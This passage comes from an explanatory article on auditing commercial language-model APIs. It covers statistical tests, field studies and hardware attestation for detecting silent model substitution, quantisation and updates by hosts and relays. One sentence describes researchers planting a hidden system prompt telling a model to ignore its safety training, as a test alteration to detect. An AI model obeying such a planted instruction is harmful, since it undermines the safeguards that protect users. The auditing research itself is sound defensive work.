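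Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude think less because the company was short of computing power. Anthropic insists that it never intentionally degrades its models, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort and shorter histories reduce both waiting times and costs, so Claude's behaviour would look the same whichever one Anthropic meant to reduce.

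In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous testing in production, and tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy. These measures may well have improved its monitoring of the servers, but the failures seven months later were in the harness.

Anthropic's promises of April 2026 apply directly to the harness. The company said that more of its staff would use exactly the version that the public gets, that every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and that changes that might make Claude less capable would reach users gradually, after a trial period. Anthropic also wants to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had that access. Opus 4.6 did not find it.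 One bug that Anthropic already knew about is a weak test of how many unknown bugs the reviewer would catch.

Later release notes confirm that Anthropic kept to its decision on effort. When it made Opus 4.8 the default model for several groups of customers in late May 2026, it set the effort to high. Release notes don't show whether Anthropic runs the trial periods and internal evaluations it promised, so customers can't check this unless Anthropic publishes the results.

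## Checking hosted models against their published weights

Users who thought Claude had got worse had no trusted copy to compare it with. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and collect as many reference replies as they like. Many companies host such a model under the same name, and an auditor can compare any host's replies with the reference replies at any time, without waiting for an update.

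Hosts can save money by running a quantised copy or a smaller model instead of the published weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) define model substitution as a provider serving a different model from the one it advertises. They note that this can happen without intent to deceive, for example if a busy host sends some requests to a less busy variant of the model.

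### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample test. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the auditor uses prompt $x$, and let $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the reference and the host give reply $y$ to it. The hypothesis under test is that the two are equal:

$$H_0: \pi(x)P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

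Counting exact matches between replies is nearly useless because so many replies are possible. Llama 3, one of Meta's open-weight models, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{255}$ possible replies of 50 tokens. An auditor who collects a few hundred replies will rarely see the same one twice.

Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar two replies are, using a string kernel based on the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two strings differ). The kernel counts the positions at which they agree:

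$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter replies. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity within each source to the average similarity between the two sources. For a single prompt it is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

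If the host runs the reference model, its replies resemble the reference's replies as much as those resemble each other, and the terms cancel.

Suppose a prompt asks where someone went for a walk, and the auditor collects three replies from each source:

| Reference | Host |
|---|---|
| in the park | at a park |
| in the garden | at a lake |
| near the park | at the lake |

If each word counts as one token, the three pairs of reference replies agree at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The host's three pairs also average 1.67. The nine pairs that mix the two sources agree at 5 positions in total, an average of 0.56. The MMD is therefore 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.56, or about 2.22.

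To judge whether 2.22 is large, the auditor can recompute it for every way of dividing the same six replies into two groups of three. There are ten ways, and none of the other nine gives more than 0.56. A result this extreme would occur by chance one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the 5% level. With four replies from each source, there would be 35 ways, and the most extreme result would be significant.

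The kernel compares replies position by position, so "in the park" and "right in the park" have no matches. It can also miss a difference between the two sources. Suppose the reference answers "red red" or "blue blue" and the host answers "red blue" or "blue red", each with equal probability. The sources never give the same reply, but every average in the formula is 1, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this because the kernel worked well on the kinds of changes that hosts are likely to make.

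They tested it on models they had altered themselves, using methods that included quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The 25 prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

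The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. These services often return text without marking the tokens, so the researchers had to compare characters instead, which lowers the test's power. In trials with known models, the character-based test still detected nearly every model swap, but it caught swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

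They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy, at the 1% level, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. If all 31 had been faithful, a 1% false alarm rate would have produced less than one failure on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

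A failed test doesn't show what the host changed. In one published example, the model had to complete a citation for a book of interviews about horror films. The reference model invented various publishers and dates, but all three of Perplexity's replies gave St. Martin's Press, 1988. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's output was less varied than it should have been. A host running the correct weights would produce this pattern if it used a lower temperature than the auditor requested.

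The size of the MMD gives some indication of how much a hosted model differs from the published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from those weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the MMD is a poor guide to differences in quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

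Passing the test does not prove that a host uses the weights exactly as published. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that alter the output distribution. One of them, Together, said that it quantised models. Its tested endpoints passed, so either they were not quantised or the test missed the change.

An audit of the most expensive endpoint cost $0.14 with the Wikipedia prompts and $0.93 with general instructions. Running the reference model can cost much more, because a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB of memory just to hold its weights at 16 bits each.

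### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts to the host many times, which is unlike ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the host only once and takes its prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The auditor also gets 100 replies from the reference model to each prompt.

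The reference model then scores every reply, including the host's. At each position it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the software records the rank of the token in the reply. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. A reply whose four tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 10th would score (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 2.30)/4, or 0.85. A high score means the reply contains tokens the reference model ranks as unlikely.

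If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is simply a 101st draw from the distribution that produced the other hundred. Nothing sets it apart from them, so when the auditor sorts all 101 scores, the host's reply is equally likely to land in any place. Zhu and colleagues express its place as a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{\text{reference scores below the host's}\} + U \cdot \#\{\text{reference scores equal to the host's}\}\right)$$

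Here $m$ is the number of reference replies and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Over many prompts, a faithful host's values of $r$ should be uniform, meaning spread evenly between 0 and 1. A host whose model makes stranger choices than the reference will have too many values near 1, and one that lowers the temperature will have too many near 0.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the values are. With $n$ prompts and the values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

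$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of about 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD, allowing each test 100 replies from the host. They imagined hosts that send anything from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that did no better than its 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05. The results for quantised copies of three small models were:

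| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test clearly outperformed MMD on the 4-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, but neither test detected 8-bit copies well. Other changes were easier to detect. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 and MMD between 0.75 and 0.82. The rank test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass, whether the examples were harmless instructions or harmful answers. It also did best when the substitute was a different model.

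On live services, both tests showed that Llama 3.2 3B differed from the reference at two hosts, Nebius and Novita. Their results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, where MMD raised an alarm in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced MMD's alarm rate to 21%.

The researchers also ran the same weights on a different type of chip. The rank test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of these trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, although both had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Rounding differences between chips may explain some of the excess. An auditor whose hardware differs from the host's should therefore be cautious about a marginal result.

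### Substitutions that output tests miss

Cai and colleagues also found 8-bit copies hard to detect. For each of four models, they trained classifiers to distinguish the original's text from that of its 8-bit copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. An earlier study had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%.

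Asking a model to identify itself works even less well. The models tested usually named their family and developer, but gave correct answers about their size or number format less than 5% of the time.

Model Equality Testing had power below 20% on the smaller models with 8-bit weights, and usually close to 5%. This is consistent with the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, because their figure covers several kinds of alteration, some much larger. Users may reasonably care less about a change they cannot detect in hundreds of replies. But Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation can affect a model's safety or introduce biases, and a test of general text might not detect either.

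Mixing makes any substitution harder to detect. If a host sends a share $s$ of requests to the substitute and the rest to the advertised model, then

$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = s^2 \times \text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

because the statistic is a squared distance. At a share of one fifth, it falls to 4% of its full value, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. The routing fault that Anthropic reported in 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and at that share the statistic would be less than a ten-thousandth of its full value.

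All these tests assume that the host treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. A host that treats test queries differently can pass.

Log probabilities contain more information than text, and Cai and colleagues at first recommended them as the stronger check where a host provides them. A revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* instead describes software-only methods as "fundamentally unreliable", because methods that use log probabilities fail under the natural variation between runs. Chauvin and colleagues could average out much of this variation by repeatedly sending the same request to one endpoint. Averaging does not help an auditor whose chips round differently from the host's, because that difference is present in every run.

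### Relays that resell closed models

Nobody outside the developer can run the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol. However, many people buy access to such models through relays, which are companies that pass requests on to the developer. An auditor can check a relay by comparing its responses with those from the developer's API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studies unofficial relays that sell access to language models without documenting where they send the requests. Their customers include researchers who can't afford the official service or live where the developer doesn't offer it. The study examined 92 research projects that used language-model APIs, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 had used such a relay. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then traced these relays' addresses through public code and identified 17 services and 187 papers linked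 to them.

They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends specially written questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) failed, and three more gave answers far from the official model's. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three relays.

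These are strong results, but the failure rate may not hold for the other 14 services, because Zhang and colleagues chose the three for their popularity and range of models. They also caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. On their own, the low medical scores show only that the relays did not reproduce the official model's behaviour. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, which makes some of the affected papers impossible to check.

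*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper audit that needs only short replies. Each of its five prompts asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when asked to choose at random. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official API, stores the counts, and later compares them with 50 answers per prompt from the relay.

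Suppose the official model answers "blue" 600 times, "green" 300 times and "red" 100 times, and the relay's 50 answers split 20, 20 and 10. If both had the same distribution, the relay's expected counts would be about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2. A chi-squared test squares each gap between observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total across both sources is 9.3, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time.

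The method then combines the five probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_5$, in a way that lets one strong result stand out:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right] \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If the other four prompts in the example showed no evidence of a difference, with a probability of 0.5 each, the combined probability would be about 4.7%, just low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

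Miao and colleagues tested the audit on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the stored answers. Every substitute was a different model from the one claimed, so the results do not show whether the audit would catch a quantised copy of the same model.

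The audit also flags relays that serve the right model with different settings. The researchers tested 26 changes, such as adding a system prompt or lowering the temperature. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change. A relay might add a system prompt for harmless reasons, so a failed audit doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the relay for an explanation.

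Stored answers can also go out of date. If the developer silently updates the official model after the auditor has collected them, an honest relay will pass on the new version's answers and fail the check. The auditor can guard against this by resending a few of the prompts to the official API before accusing anyone.

### Routing that the company announces

Some products switch between models by design. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered more than one model, and a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each message. OpenAI described this arrangement in its launch announcement.

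If a relay says it uses a particular fallback model when it is busy, its answers should be compared with those expected from a mixture of the two models. Miao and colleagues offer a way to do this by estimating the share $s$ of requests sent to the fallback. If the advertised model chooses "blue" 60% of the time and the fallback 20%, the relay should answer "blue" with probability $0.6 - 0.4s$, so an observed rate of 50% suggests that $s$ is about a quarter. The full method finds the share that best explains the answers to all five prompts. In simulations with an even split between the two models, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The researchers did not test the method on a live relay, and their simulations assumed that every request was equally likely to go to the fallback.

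A switch can also be accidental. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. According to the report, LM Studio's server ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running. An application that requested a different model would have received a normal reply from the one that was running.

### Proofs that need the host's help

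A host can offer better evidence of its honesty than its replies, such as a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method lets anyone verify that a particular model produced an output from a given input, without seeing the model's weights or relying on samples or thresholds. But generating these proofs can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. At one such proof per token, a 50-token reply would take about 34 hours, and language models are far larger than MobileNet. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still considered the overhead substantial for large language models.

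TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, is faster than cryptographic proof but less certain. While the model generates a reply, the host records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. An auditor who has the weights repeats the calculations on the finished text and checks that the fingerprints match, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than generating the reply because the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them at once. A match is strong evidence that the claimed model processed that text.

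The third option relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can sign a report of what it has loaded. *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, by Phala, a company that sells such a service, describes two reports that a customer can check. The report from the graphics chip covers its firmware and the program loaded on it, and the report from the main processor covers the operating system and the application. The customer compares both with known values before sending anything.

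Cai and colleagues expect this to slow a model down much less than zero-knowledge proofs would, but it works only on certain chips and only if the host adopts it. The signed reports identify the software the host loaded. They identify the model only if that software includes the weights or checks them against a known hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. The reports describe the system only at the time of measurement, so an attacker who later corrupts its memory may go unnoticed.

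Customers can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model from the published file. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without revealing the weights, and customers could then see when the hash changed. They would learn of every unannounced update to the measured software, whether or not it affected their work.

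## Hourly monitoring of commercial endpoints

A customer whose host offers no signed reports or proofs can detect changes only from the endpoint's replies. Noticing an update soon after it happens requires repeated testing, and most tests cost too much to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Two recent methods cost between a few cents and a few dollars a year per endpoint because they request only one token at a time. Researchers who ran them on commercial services in 2025 and 2026 found 45 probable changes but could firmly link only one to a provider's announcement.

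### One letter and one token

Chauvin and colleagues found the change at Crusoe using log probability tracking. Each time the model gives a one-token reply to the letter "x", this method records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Most providers that return log probabilities list the top 20 candidates, but xAI lists eight, and Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure list five.

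A single token can be enough to detect a change because the effects of fine-tuning and quantisation are not confined to one subject. Both usually alter all of a model's weights, so a model fine-tuned on legal documents will probably also give slightly different scores to the tokens that might follow "x".

Since the readings fluctuate even without an update, the method compares averages. It takes $N$ readings from each of two periods and calculates each token's average log probability in the first period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average gap over all $n$ tokens that appeared in either period:

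$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

Suppose only three tokens ever appear:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| "Hello" | −1.18 | −1.04 | 0.14 |
| "X" | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.06 |

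The statistic is 0.30 divided by 3, or 0.10. The probability of "It" has fallen from about 59% to 54%. An observer who saw only the text would need many hundreds of replies to establish this. Whether 0.10 is large depends on how much the readings usually vary. The method checks this with a permutation test, the two-sample test with random splits described earlier.

### TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in total. The models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step. The examples were real users' conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what such models already write and so make the change harder to detect. Other versions had random noise added to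 their weights, or some of their weights removed. The researchers mixed their test prompts with other traffic so that the readings fluctuated as they would on a busy server.

They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra:

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
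| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the benchmark does not establish that log probability tracking is the better detector overall, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. The costs are based on one reply to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The tests used ten readings from each period, so at this rate a monitor would need ten hours to collect the readings for the new period. Taking all ten every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

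The methods differed more on the smallest changes. If an ROC AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, log probability tracking could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions could detect a change only when at least one weight in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were. Using longer prompts of about 33 tokens improved the score by only about one percentage point.

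All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single ordinary step. A provider could therefore fine-tune a model this way for some time before an outside monitor noticed. The benchmark contains no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so its scores may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell.

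### Why hourly tests need a different threshold

An hourly test at the 5% level would raise 438 false alarms a year on one unchanged endpoint and nearly 83,000 on 189 unchanged endpoints, the number in the field study. The false alarms would cluster because consecutive tests share most of their readings, but their expected number would be the same.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000057 for a year of hourly tests on one endpoint. A permutation test with ten readings from each period cannot produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 readings into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups leaves $S$ unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.0000108.

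In the field, Chauvin and colleagues used a cruder rule. Every hour they calculated $S$ from the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition reduces false alarms from endpoints whose readings always vary a lot. They did not base either threshold on a calculated false alarm rate, because nobody outside the companies knew when the endpoints had changed.

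The first condition is strict. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the 0.10 change in the three-token example would not have counted. The study therefore probably missed many changes as small as those in TinyChange.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint monitored for one year.

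| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
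| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

A typical endpoint in this group therefore changed noticeably a little less than once a year. There were slightly fewer than 37 separate events, because two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model.

OpenAI's result is unlikely to be due to chance. At the average rate of the other nine providers, its endpoints would have had about seven changes in the same time. This supports the company's claim that it doesn't silently change the models in its API, at least for large changes. The claim doesn't cover copies of its models hosted elsewhere, and the researchers detected a change in GPT-4o on Azure between June and December.

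Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But assuming that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, endpoints serving open-weight models changed about four times as often as those serving closed models (1.08 versus 0.27 changes per endpoint-year). Publishing the weights does little to keep an endpoint stable, because the host chooses the number format, software and hardware.

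In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's reply makes the alarms there more believable but does not confirm any particular one.

### Prompts on the border

Log probability tracking doesn't work on the three quarters of endpoints that return no log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a black-box alternative, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, almost any change to the model breaks the tie.

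Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.01. By the temperature formula, the probability of the favoured token becomes:

| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At temperature 1, an observer would need several hundred thousand replies to detect this update. At temperature 0.001, a handful would be enough, because a prompt that used to produce two answers now produces only one. If one token had led by a full point before the update, the model would have given the same answer before and after it at any low temperature, and the observer would not have detected the change.

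Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how detectable a small update is by a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^{\top} J^{\top} \Sigma J h$$

Here $h$ is the direction in which the update moves the weights, $J$ describes how fast each token's score changes as the weights move, and $\Sigma$ describes the randomness of sampling at temperature $T$. For a given update size and number of replies, this ratio alone determines how often the best possible test misses the change.

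With only two candidate tokens, the formula is easier to follow. If their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, and the update changes the gap between their scores at rate $g$, it becomes

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2}$$

With a tie, $p(1-p)$ is a quarter at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls. Without a tie, the weaker token's probability shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by $T^2$. If $g$ is 1, a tie at temperature 0.1 gives a ratio of 25, and a gap of one point between the scores gives about 0.005. The theorem states the same for any number of tokens. If $k$ tokens share the top score, then as $T$ approaches zero

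$$\text{SNR}^2 \to 0 \ \text{ if } k = 1, \qquad \text{SNR}^2 \to \infty \ \text{ if } k \ge 2$$

The second result does not hold if an update moves all the tied scores by the same amount, because they stay tied. Chauvin and colleagues show that this happens for almost no direction of change.

Exact ties should be extremely rare among scores with unlimited precision, but the researchers found many, which they attribute to rounding and to variation between identical requests. In the bfloat16 format, for example, scores between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125, so two nearly equal scores can easily round to the same number.

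The theory describes temperatures close to zero, but B3IT normally runs at exactly zero. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at zero than just above it, for reasons he cannot fully explain. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to look for border inputs, but only experiments can show whether they work on real services.

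### Finding the ties and watching them

B3IT finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. The search misses some border inputs, because a prompt with two equally likely first tokens returns the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, finding each one takes about 400 requests. B3IT then samples each border input it found 50 times to record its normal behaviour.

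On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an ROC AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 even on models fine-tuned for a single step.

These results come from five border inputs with three new replies to each, and so few replies make the alarm rule important. The paper's basic algorithm reports a change if any prompt produces a token in one period that it does not produce in the other. With a two-way tie and three new replies, an unchanged model shows only one of the two tokens with probability

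$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

With these settings, each of the five prompts has a 25% chance of triggering a false alarm, so a monitor that followed the basic rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks ($1 - 0.75^5$).

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged a distance over the prompts. The total variation distance between the old shares $p_i$ and the new shares $q_i$ is

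$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If two tokens each made up 50% of the old replies, three new replies that split two to one give a distance of 0.17, and three identical replies give 0.5. On an unchanged endpoint, the average over five such prompts reaches the alarm threshold of 0.5 only if the three replies to each prompt are identical. If the prompts are independent, this happens with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%.

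The lower false alarm rate makes the test less sensitive. If an update broke only four of the five ties and introduced no new tokens, the average would reach 0.5 only a quarter of the time. A false alarm rate of 0.1% is still too high for a monitor that reports every hourly alarm, because it would produce about nine false alarms per endpoint each year. The calculation also assumes that replies are independent, but requests sent in the same second may share a server and a batch, so their replies may agree more often than by chance.

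### Eight changes in 23 days

In the field study, the researchers searched 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. They checked those 53 once a day for 23 days, though they estimate that hourly checks would have cost $0.52 per endpoint per year. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Random draws were very unlikely to produce that pattern, but the rule also excluded any fault that lasted less than four days and any change in the first or last few days of the study.

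Eight endpoints changed. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, according to its public changelog. The second model is newer and has twice as many parameters, but customers could keep using the old name. Together had announced the switch, so it was not a silent update.

Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar. They have no explanation for the remaining five changes.

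Eight changes in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. But the two studies covered different endpoints, and the border-input test detects much smaller changes than the earlier rule could. With only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one and five. Together, the studies support a rough estimate of one to a few detectable changes per endpoint each year, with large differences between providers.

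### Adding up the evidence

Stability Monitor, a system from Project VAIL, uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it does not have to search for border inputs. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* and point out that B3IT may have to find new border inputs after every change, because the update that breaks the old ties also creates new ones elsewhere.

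Every few hours, Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests and keeps the first token of each reply. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token as a point in space. The resulting set of points is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare an old fingerprint $X$ with a new one $Y$, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

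$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old token and a new one, and the other two are the average distances within each set. If nothing has changed, the terms cancel except for sampling noise. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers whose points are one unit apart, and the share of the first answer falls from 80% to 50%. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.5 − 0.32 − 0.5 = 0.18.

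A permutation test turns the total into a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing has changed. Stability Monitor then combines the p-values over time with a method that allows for repeated testing. The method relies on e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. An e-value behaves like the payout on a £1 bet that the endpoint has changed, at odds that give the gambler no advantage if it hasn't. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each new test has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The monitor can therefore check after every test and raise an alarm at the first time $t$ when

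$$E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

and the chance of a false alarm stays below $\alpha$ however long it runs. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses this rule to examine a text token by token and stop as soon as the evidence suffices. An ordinary p-value gives no such protection to someone who keeps looking until a result is significant.

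One simple way to convert a p-value into an e-value is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5, and four of them in a row multiply to 39, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71, so the product tends to shrink while the endpoint stays the same. After a long quiet period, a monitor that only multiplied its e-values would need a lot of new evidence to raise an alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a variant called an e-detector, which statisticians developed to detect when a change occurs.

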